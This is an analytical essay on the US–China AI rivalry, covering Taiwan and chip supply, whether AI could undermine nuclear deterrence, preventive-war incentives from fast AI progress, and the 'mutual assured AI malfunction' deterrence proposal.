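Ideology still divides the rivals. Daly (2022), in *China and the United States*, cites Document 9, a 2013 Communist Party directive that banned seven topics, including Western constitutional democracy and universal values. President Biden described the rivalry in 2021 as a contest between democracies and autocracies. But Beijing mainly wants to stay in power, and it does not arm revolutionary movements around the world as Moscow did. That removes one cause of the wars that killed millions during the first Cold War.

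### Berlin and Taiwan

Berlin was the most dangerous place in Europe until 1961. Stalin blockaded the western half of the city in 1948, and in 1958 Khrushchev threatened to end the Western powers' right of access. In 1961 East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, which trapped its citizens but stopped the flight of refugees that had driven the crisis. That October, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point. In 1971 the four powers that had occupied Germany signed an agreement on access. Both sides knew where the boundary ran, and an attack on West Berlin would have killed American soldiers on the first day.

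Taiwan has no comparable settlement. It has its own elected government, and the People's Republic has never ruled it. The United States acknowledges China's claim without endorsing it, sells Taiwan weapons, and does not say whether it would fight for the island. American officials hope this ambiguity will restrain both China and Taiwan, but it leaves Chinese leaders to guess how the United States would respond to an attack. A blockade could also begin without killing any Americans, and an American president would then have to choose whether to escalate.

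The Taiwan Strait was a nuclear flashpoint in the first Cold War. When China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, American commanders planned nuclear strikes on the mainland, but President Eisenhower insisted on starting with conventional weapons. China had no nuclear weapons then. Today its DF-26 missile, which can reach American bases in the western Pacific, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. American forces would have strong reasons to destroy such missiles early in a war over Taiwan. If they hit nuclear-armed ones by mistake, they could escalate the war inadvertently, because Beijing could conclude that an attack on its nuclear deterrent had begun.

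Taiwan, the island over which the United States and China are most likely to fight, also makes most of the advanced chips that AI companies need. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that it had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, and new factories elsewhere, including in Arizona, have only begun to reduce that dependence. The United States is buying less from China and more from Taiwan. Imports from Taiwan rose by $85 billion in 2025 to $201 billion, and Newsday links the increase to companies buying chips and other equipment for AI.

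An invader could not simply take over Taiwan's chip industry. The factories depend on machines, chemicals and technical support from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and they would probably stop working soon after a war began. China also buys Taiwanese chips, so an attack would damage its own economy, a deterrent some people call the "silicon shield". But American export controls already keep the best AI chips from China, so American AI companies would lose more than Chinese ones if Taiwan's factories stopped.

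The shield is therefore weakest for the chips that matter most to the AI contest. A Chinese leader who believed that AI would decide the rivalry might see some advantage in halting production, while an American president with the same belief would have another reason to defend the island. But China claimed Taiwan for decades before the island made any advanced chips, and chips alone probably would not lead Beijing to attack or deter it from attacking.

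### The case against calling it a cold war

Critics of the phrase "AI cold war" think using it makes the danger worse. A review by He and Heeks of 62 academic publications that use the phrase found three main complaints: it exaggerates China's abilities, serves American technology companies, and encourages the conflict it describes. The evidence for exaggeration is becoming dated. The review cites a comparison of 61 notable American AI models with 15 Chinese ones, but in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as some leading American ones.

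The complaint about self-fulfilling rhetoric is better supported. According to He and Heeks, American talk of AI as a security matter feeds similar talk in China, and vice versa. They also cite the US government's China Initiative, a campaign against espionage that critics accused of racial profiling. It left some Chinese-American scientists so anxious that they considered leaving the country. Such a campaign cuts contacts between researchers that might otherwise correct each side's view of the other.

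*The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that the idea of a new Cold War serves corporate interests because fear of China gives Silicon Valley "crucial insulation from democracy". Its examples include an August 2026 essay in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, treated obstacles to building data centres as a national security risk. But the article also notes that the industry worried about the first Trump administration's sanctions on Chinese firms, and that some chip companies lobbied hard against Biden's export controls. Companies seem to have adopted the idea of a new Cold War after both parties in Washington had accepted it. They may well exploit the idea, but that does not show it is false.

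The Chinese government blames "some political forces" in the United States for pushing the countries towards a new cold war. Global Times' *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), an editorial in a Communist Party newspaper, uses an analogy from *The New York Times* to argue that Washington treats AI like a nuclear weapon, which one country must monopolise, while China treats it like nuclear energy, which countries can share under common safety rules. China's many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, give this argument some support. But the editorial does not mention the Chinese armed forces, which according to He and Heeks have been shifting towards "intelligentized warfare".

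Daly had thought the cold-war framing dangerous, but by March 2022 he considered it inevitable. He accepted the two usual objections, that China is a stronger rival than the Soviet Union was and that its economy is tied to America's. But he argued that hostility had become an organising principle in both societies, and that security now drove economic policy, whereas trade had once steadied the relationship. "If this isn't a Cold War, the term has no meaning," he wrote. Daly is right by the usual definition of a cold war. His critics could still be right that the name does harm, since even an accurate description can make leaders more suspicious.

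### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

The strongest version of the race story is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that either the United States or China would build it first, and that the winner would determine the future of the free world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, replied in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was in such a race, and that American rhetoric could provoke one.

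China's published plans mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. According to the Brookings Institution's *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, the 2017 national AI plan called for the country to become a global leader in AI by 2030. That is a goal of industrial leadership. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices of more than 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Jacobin likewise describes a strategy of spreading practical tools through the economy.

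Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company aims for AI with general human abilities, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025. They could pursue these goals without a government race, as American companies do, and the Chinese government could take over the effort if it came to see such AI as decisive.

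Public plans are also limited evidence, because a government that wanted a decisive lead would have reason to hide that goal. The record supports the view that China is competing hard in AI and wants to lead, but not that Beijing has staked its future on superintelligence. American leaders who believe they are in a race to superintelligence have less reason to slow down for safety. Washington made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

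### How the differences affect the danger

The smaller arsenals reduce the harm a war could do. Trade, the absence of armies facing each other and China's limited interest in exporting revolution probably make war less likely in an ordinary year. Taiwan raises the risk because its unsettled status can produce crises, and China's smaller arsenal and mix of nuclear and conventional missiles could make those crises harder to control.

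Taiwan could easily outweigh the other differences. In the earlier example, 38 quiet years and two crisis years carried a 25% chance of war overall. If trade and distance halved the risk in quiet years but Taiwan added a third crisis year, the total would rise to about 30%. Such a rivalry would be calmer than the first Cold War most of the time but more likely to end in war, even before accounting for AI.

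## Whether nuclear deterrence survives AI, in theory

A crisis over Taiwan would be more dangerous if AI made either side's nuclear weapons easier to destroy. Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system. If AI made counterforce reliable, a rival could lose its second-strike capability. Several detailed studies conclude that this is unlikely between well-armed states. But a government may act on the fear of losing its weapons even when they are safe.

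### How AI could threaten an arsenal

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about the subject in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, discussed how AI could undermine nuclear deterrence in an interview with 80,000 Hours. An attacker could try to find and destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. AI would help mainly by sorting data. The United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Software trained on images of launchers, including those that China parades through Beijing, could shrink the area that an attacker has to search and bomb. To find submarines, software could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar used to look for wakes.

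An attacker could also disable the command network, probably with a cyberattack, so that surviving weapons never receive the order to fire. Or it could build missile defences good enough to shoot down whatever survives. These methods work best together, because a missile that escapes the first strike may still receive no launch order or be intercepted.

A government that sees a rival gaining these abilities will try to protect its weapons. It may disperse its launchers or turn to riskier postures such as launching on warning. Each step makes an accidental launch more likely and can alarm the other side. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) points out that even without tracking launchers continuously, an attacker may want to strike if it can see that they are about to leave their bases. That incentive would destroy crisis stability, the condition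 in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. On average, 100 × (1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survive is p^100. If p is 95%, five launchers survive on average, and the attacker has a 0.6% chance of destroying all 100. If p is 99%, one survives on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 37%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need p to be about 99.9%.

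| Launchers | Average survivors at 95% | Chance of destroying all at 95% | Average survivors at 99% | Chance of destroying all at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 36% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 1 | 37% |
| 300 | 15 | under 0.001% | 3 | 5% |

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose all 100 launchers wait for orders from one command network, and the attacker has a 30% chance of disabling it. If the network fails, no surviving launcher can fire. The attacker's chance of escaping retaliation rises from 0.6% to about 30%, although the average number of launchers able to fire falls only from 5 to 3.5. A government that only counted its launchers would miss this weakness. Backup networks would fix much of it, since three networks that each had an independent 30% chance of failing would all fail less than 3% of the time.

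Shared weaknesses can ruin the attacker's plan too. If the same software looks for every launcher, a trick that works against it once may work everywhere. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force test, reported in 2021, of a program that recognised targets well under perfect conditions. When the testers changed the sensor's angle and the number of missiles in view, the program was right about 25% of the time but reported an accuracy of 90%. An attacker who trusted such a program against 100 launchers might expect ten to survive and instead face 75. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, but the defender can still choose conditions that are new to the software.

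### The case for concern

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. According to a summary of one of Lieber's talks at King's College London, accurate weapons have made hardened missile silos less protective, and remote sensing has made arsenals harder to conceal. Accuracy matters so much because a warhead's ability to destroy a silo is roughly proportional to Y^(2/3) / d², where Y is its explosive yield and d is its typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance therefore does as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

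The current generation of AI appeared after their article and mainly strengthens their argument about concealment. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce abilities and avoid reducing its arsenal. That advice would give a Chinese planner who took it seriously a good reason to build more missiles.

In an earlier article, *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), the two also argued that deterring countries from using nuclear weapons during conventional wars would become much harder. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) asks how AI could turn such a war nuclear by mistake. His later book, *AI and the Bomb*, opens with an imagined nuclear exchange between the United States and China over Taiwan. Software that picks targets for conventional forces could cause inadvertent escalation by selecting a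 radar or a launcher that also serves the nuclear forces.

Johnson's concern is harder to dismiss than the fear of a splendid first strike, because it does not require anyone to find every weapon, or even to want to. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that autonomous weapons with AI-made targeting plans could hit nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation, and writes that India launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is mildly reassuring, but the fighting lasted only four days, and a longer war over Taiwan could include many such attacks.

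### Why submarines and launchers are hard to find

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so submarine hunters rely mostly on low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts and shipping noise increasingly drowns out. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. Wakes don't help much either. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no waves that a satellite could detect.

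AI can pick out faint signals from noise, but it cannot recover a signal that never reaches the sensor. The attacker could deploy far more sensors, including underwater drones, but the drones have short endurance and would often have to operate in waters the other side patrols. The defender could respond by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. An essay for West Point's Modern War Institute suggests that the defender could also use drones that imitate a submarine's signature.

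From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy thinks this advantage never came close to allowing a first strike that would have left the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. But the episode shows that a navy can be slow to notice that its submarines have become easier to find.

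Mobile launchers are easier to see than submarines. Cameras on satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have about 30% of the time over land, so continuous tracking requires radar. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and could observe fast-moving vehicles at most two-thirds of the time. Cost protects launchers less than it used to, because companies now build small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each covers about a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 study, but Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

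The attacker must still tell launchers from ordinary traffic. Suppose 100 launchers are disguised among 100,000 lorries and the software correctly classifies 99% of each. It will flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 lorries, so only 9% of the vehicles it flags will be launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile in a vehicle that looked exactly like a common lorry, so even the sharpest satellite picture could not have exposed it. MacDonald finds in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that simple changes in how a country operates its launchers can easily keep them safe today, and that technical countermeasures could do so into the near future.

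Launchers also move while the attacker's missile is in flight. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres after 30 minutes. If each warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, the attacker would need at least 44 to cover that circle. If the missile is fired from a submarine near the coast and arrives in ten minutes, five might be enough. Flight time can therefore matter as much as tracking, and AI does little to shorten it.

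### AI-aided missile defence

Missile defence could turn a fairly good first strike into a successful one. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale puts current American defences at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target, and calls them grossly inadequate. Yet they might stop a small retaliation. Suppose five missiles with one warhead each survive a first strike, and the defender fires eight interceptors at each. If the interceptors fail independently, the chance of stopping all five is about 99%.

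If each of the five missiles also releases nine decoys that the defence cannot distinguish from warheads, it faces 50 objects with only 44 interceptors. The chance of stopping all five warheads falls to about 3%. AI could help by learning to recognise decoys, but it would need reliable data on how they look in flight. As Winter-Levy notes, a country that expects its rival to watch its missile tests can make those tests misleading.

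Pimpale expects AI to help more by making weapons cheaper. He thinks a superpower could eventually afford thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space, more than twice the number of satellites SpaceX plans for Starlink, the largest constellation so far. Winter-Levy, by contrast, told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The two views differ mostly on how far AI would lower manufacturing costs. Even if Pimpale is right about cost, rivals would see the interceptors going up and have time to respond.

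They would also have other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, partly because it is concerned about American missile defences. A desperate government could smuggle nuclear devices into an enemy's cities in advance. These alternatives preserve deterrence but create other dangers, since a hidden bomb is harder to guard than a missile in a silo.

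### The strike that nobody can test

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, makes a broader argument in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume from the RAND Corporation and Perry World House. He doubts that any AI, even a superintelligence, could reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success. Such a strike would need thousands of steps to go right at nearly the same time, from the sensors to the missiles to the people carrying out orders. Nobody could rehearse it against the real target, and the attacker would not discover an error in the estimate until the other side retaliated.

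The problem of testing also limits attacks on command networks. An attacker cannot test its malware on a rival's real nuclear network, because the rival could mistake the test for the start of a war. It has to practise on a model built from whatever its spies have learned. Governments can also isolate these systems from outside networks and use printed codes. Fetter and Sankaran add that large numbers of small satellites could replace the few big ones on which warning and communications now depend, so some of the technology that exposes launchers would also protect launch orders. Britain's submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

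Fearon concludes that even a large lead in AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to take the greater risk can win against a stronger rival. North Korea has a minuscule economy compared with America's, yet the United States has not been able to invade it or make it give up its weapons.

This argument is stronger than a list of countermeasures because it does not depend on the defender keeping up. Decoys and quieter submarines take time to build, so if AI improved very quickly, an attacker might gain an advantage before its rival could respond. The rival could also miss the change, since better software for analyzing existing data could leave no visible trace. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that such a "fast takeoff" could change their conclusion. According to Kimball, leading technologists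 warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research, so a fast takeoff is no longer a remote possibility. But even after one, a president who ordered a first strike would be relying on an AI system to have found every Chinese weapon, and would be risking American cities if it had missed any.

Some strategists reply that an attacker need not destroy everything. American policy has long included "damage limitation", the idea that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Academic supporters of mutual assured destruction answer that no government would choose to lose two. In the earlier formula, counterforce reduces both the chance of retaliation, r, and the loss, L, but r × L can remain far above any gain. Even if an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, there is a 63% chance that at least one survives.

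Damage limitation makes more sense to a leader who thinks nuclear war is coming anyway, because the choice is then between being hit by a few weapons and being hit by hundreds. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis, when each side suspects the other is about to attack.

### When a mistaken belief is enough

In a simple model of reciprocal fear, a government believes that its rival will strike with probability q. It loses A if it waits and the rival strikes, and it loses B to whatever retaliation gets through if it strikes first. Striking first looks better when q × A is larger than B, which means that q is larger than B / A. When both arsenals are secure, striking first saves almost nothing, so B / A is close to one and a government would wait unless it was nearly certain of an attack.

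Suppose the stronger side believes that AI would let it destroy most of its rival's weapons. If A is 100 and B is 20, the stronger side has a reason to strike once it thinks the chance of an attack is above 20%. For the weaker side, which could destroy few of its rival's weapons, B might be 95, so a full first strike remains nearly pointless. Defense Priorities describes a common view that smaller nuclear states have incentives to "go early and go massively". The calculation supports going early more than going massively. The weaker side has more reason to disperse its launchers, prepare to launch on warning or use one or two weapons as a threat than to launch a full first strike.

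Every quantity in the calculation is a leader's estimate and may be wrong. If a president wrongly thinks that B is 20, the missiles that would actually survive a first strike will not deter him from launching one. If Chinese leaders wrongly think that he believes this, they may put their forces on alert, which makes a false alarm like those of 1979 and 1983 more dangerous. In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Deterrence is safest when the potential attacker doubts that a first strike would work and the defender is confident that it would fail.

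AI could create both kinds of doubt. The RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks it may be most useful for deception and could act as what Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* calls a "fog of war machine". Fake signals and decoys would make a disarming strike look riskier, but the defender might also doubt that its own sensors and communications still worked. The Modern War Institute essay similarly predicts that uncertainty will reduce the temptation to strike first but encourage arms races and more aggressive spying.

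Horowitz draws a related conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The less confident a state is in its second strike, the more likely it is to put AI to risky uses, such as automating parts of its warning system. A state can therefore create a real danger by responding to a threat that doesn't exist, so American officials who boast about AI wonder weapons may do harm even if the weapons never work.

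### Plans and politics

Talmadge (2019), in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, examined three cases from the first Cold War and found that new technology was sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient. Political aims and military plans did more to determine how far a war would go.

In 1986 the US Navy published a strategy that included attacking Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war. Better sensors made such attacks feasible, but the Navy could have used the same sensors to identify those submarines and avoid them. AI that locates Chinese launchers would give American commanders a similar choice.

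Talmadge's finding is a good reason not to assume that AI will automatically cause escalation. But three cases cannot settle the question, and a technology that is sometimes necessary for escalation still matters, because some conflicts would not have escalated without it. Militaries also tend to plan around what their weapons can do. For example, a navy that could not find enemy missile submarines would have had little reason to plan on sinking them.

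Kroenig, who also puts politics before technology, expects new weapons to be mostly stabilising when the United States and its allies have them and dangerous when China and Russia do, because those two want to change the existing order. Beijing would be unlikely to accept that distinction, because American counterforce threatens its weapons whatever Washington intends. Avey (2023) gives a reason for hope that applies to both sides. Leaders who know that a conventional war could escalate by accident have a reason not to start one, although this restraint works only before fighting begins.

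### How far China's smaller arsenal changes the argument

A small arsenal is much easier to destroy than a large one. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher has a 36% chance of destroying all of 20 launchers but almost no chance of destroying all of 300. China now has hundreds of warheads, so destroying its whole arsenal in a first strike would be very hard. But China has less room for error than Russia, and missile defences work best against a small retaliation, which is all that a few surviving missiles could deliver. American missile defence therefore worries Beijing more than its current performance might seem to justify.

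Some of the vulnerability of China's nuclear forces has little to do with AI. According to Pimpale, China keeps its mobile launchers in garrison during peacetime, so a surprise attacker could target the garrisons without tracking the launchers. AI would matter more in a crisis, after the launchers had left. China's silos cannot be hidden, but an attacker would have to use at least one accurate warhead on each.

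China's missile submarines would be easier to detect in the known straits they have to pass through to reach the open Pacific. Horowitz notes that even there, a reliable sensor network would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. The submarines can also stay near the Chinese coast under the protection of other forces, but they would then be farther from their targets.

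China can also build more launchers. In the example, where each launcher has a 99% chance of being destroyed, going from 100 to 300 reduces the chance of losing all of them from 37% to 5%. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) found that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their spending on finding mobile missiles, and warned that countries would offset better tracking by building up their nuclear forces. Washington may then see China's attempt to keep its second-strike capability as a bid for parity, and add weapons of its own.

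The risk that differs most from the American–Soviet case is a conventional war close to China's own nuclear forces. In a separate article on China, Talmadge argues that Beijing could reasonably fear for its nuclear deterrent in such a war, and that Chinese leaders might see limited nuclear use as their least bad option, despite their policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Better American targeting would make that fear more plausible, even if most of China's missiles were still safely hidden.

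## Whether a race for the most capable AI invites attack

A government whose nuclear weapons are safe today might still attack because it expects to be much weaker later. Strategists call this a preventive attack. They worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, could provoke one. If a government believes its rival will get AGI first and dominate everyone else, it has a reason to attack before that happens.

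### Why a promise of restraint may not help

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why they sometimes fail. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has a motive to exaggerate. Another is the commitment problem, in which a state that expects to be far stronger soon cannot credibly promise not to exploit that strength.

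Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. The first would win a war today with probability 0.5 and lose c in the fighting, so fighting now is worth 0.5 − c to it. If the balance of power were stable, both states would do better to split the prize evenly than to fight. But suppose the second state is about to gain a decisive technology, after which the first could keep only 0.1. The first then does better by attacking now if 0.5 − c is greater than 0.1, that is, if c is below 0.4. Even if the second state sincerely promises to keep to an even split, the first knows that nothing will stop the second from demanding 0.9 once it is stronger.

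Nuclear retaliation pushes c far above 0.4. If retaliation would inflict a loss of 20, in the same units as the prize, the attack makes sense only when the chance of retaliation is below 2%, even if the war causes no other losses. This is the main reason to doubt that the United States or China would start a preventive war.

The result depends on how much each government thinks is at stake. A leader who believed that losing the race would end his country's independence might value the prize at 20 as well. Attacking would then be worthwhile if the chance of retaliation were below 40%. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it, but that conclusion holds only if leaders think the stakes are roughly this high.

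### What could make the shift sudden

The commitment problem is worst when power shifts quickly. Powell (2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can explain several kinds of war that Fearon had treated separately. If the first state's share fell steadily from 0.5 to 0.1 over 20 years, it would lose only 0.02 a year, and its rival could make up for that with concessions along the way. Waiting another year would almost always leave the first state better off than going to war.

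AI that speeds up AI research could make the shift much faster, because each generation of models would help to build the next. On 5 November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of this effect at Anthropic, after working with the company's internal data and staff for 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI but called that number very uncertain.

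Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because people had replied to informal polls without much thought, and because how much faster one person works is not the same as how much faster the company progresses. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this.

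Faster progress in AI does not mean equally fast growth in military power. In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm still requires factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) similarly predicts that a state with AGI would have to find cost-effective uses for it before gaining any power, and might sometimes fail. These delays give a rival time to adapt, which weakens the case for attacking early. Cyberattacks may be an exception because malware doesn't have to be manufactured in a factory.

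### How far China trails

Since 2023 every model at the frontier has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, according to the research group Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates from 2026 differ on whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing. In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model so far, and estimated that it was eight months behind the American leaders. The center described a widening gap, though The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index showed a steady one. In July Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching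 Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap could be as large as nine months by late November, citing American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's.

Some of the disagreement comes from the timing of releases. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September, after American companies had released newer models. Some also comes from whether the gap is measured in test scores or in time, because a small difference in scores can take months to make up. Stanford University's AI Index found that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026 and concluded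 that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026).

Public comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its pace had hardly changed, but its unreleased models show otherwise. The real American lead may therefore be larger than any published figure, unless Chinese companies are holding back equally strong models.

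If progress really has doubled in speed, a seven-month lead now represents as much progress as a 14-month lead did before. If American developers kept up the new pace for a year while Chinese developers stayed at the old one, a lead worth seven months of progress at the old pace would grow to 19 months. That probably underestimates China, because Chinese developers also report that their models speed up their research, according to The Decoder.

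### The missile gap

American leaders have acted on a rival's imaginary lead before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence estimated the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1962, and Senator John F. Kennedy and others warned of a "missile gap". President Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, partly because American spy planes had found so few missiles. But the flights were secret and had covered only part of the Soviet Union.

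By September 1961, satellite photographs had led American intelligence to put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, and the true number was lower still. The United States was well ahead. But Kennedy had promised during his 1960 campaign to close the supposed gap, and he had already expanded the American missile programmes. They eventually put 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to offset the American lead. If so, the mistaken fear of a Soviet lead helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the first Cold War.

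The satellites could correct the mistake because missiles are large objects that need launchers. AI capability is harder to count. A rival can photograph data centres to estimate compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. But the same chips achieve more as software improves. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so an analyst in Beijing who tracked American data centres would probably have missed it.

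Spies and published reports can provide some of the missing information, but companies have good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that revealing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. Withholding the evidence may well be safer, but it leaves foreign governments to guess how far ahead the company is.

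### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers hope that fear of a rival's lead could keep the peace. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, which they summarised in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. They argue that no state will make a bid for AI supremacy if every state expects its rivals to sabotage such a bid. Rivals could begin by spying and covertly spoiling the training of new models, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. They expect this form of deterrence to become the norm, because no great power would stand by while another gained a monopoly on power.

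The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to strike a rival that has not yet attacked anyone. If the threat fails to deter the rival and the state carries it out, the state is launching a preventive attack.

A government might be readier to try sabotage than war because sabotage would likely do it much less harm. In the earlier example, suppose sabotage has an even chance of keeping the first state's share at 0.5 instead of 0.1. The average gain is then 0.2. But if a nuclear war would mean a loss of 20, a 1% chance that sabotage leads to one cancels that gain.

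For MAIM to work, each side must be able to see how close the other is to superintelligence and know what would provoke sabotage. The sabotage must also be effective without starting a war. Critics have challenged each of these conditions.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it much harder to follow each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Weak security at AI companies reduces this problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report in *Against racing to AGI* that experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale. Only level five would keep out the most capable state spies. Chinese intelligence can therefore probably learn a good deal about American models. But if the companies improve their security to prevent theft, Beijing will also know less about their progress.

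It is also unclear when a rival should act. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI that does AI research without people, because progress could then become explosive. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, argued in 2025 that rivals would need to draw the line earlier, while they still had time to respond. If a government had drawn the line at AI causing most of a company's speed-up, Anthropic would have crossed it by October 2026, and the government might have learned this only from METR's report in November. Anthropic has still not crossed the later line of AI doing research without people.

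Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that sabotage would be reliable enough to deter anyone. A company can restart a spoiled training run and keep copies of its models in several places. In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller describes how a state could harden its AI facilities, conceal them or make them quicker to recover. He also notes that covert attacks weaken the threat of punishment, because the victim may not know whom to punish. The victim might also retaliate against the wrong country.

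Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM, replies that a state seeking total dominance is the coercive one and that its rivals would only be defending themselves. It also predicts that Chinese analysts will understand the stakes as well as American ones do. This is a reasonable answer about who would be to blame, but it does not make the threat safe. A government that had just lost a data centre would probably not accept that the attacker had acted in self-defence, especially if it had never seen its own project as a bid for dominance.

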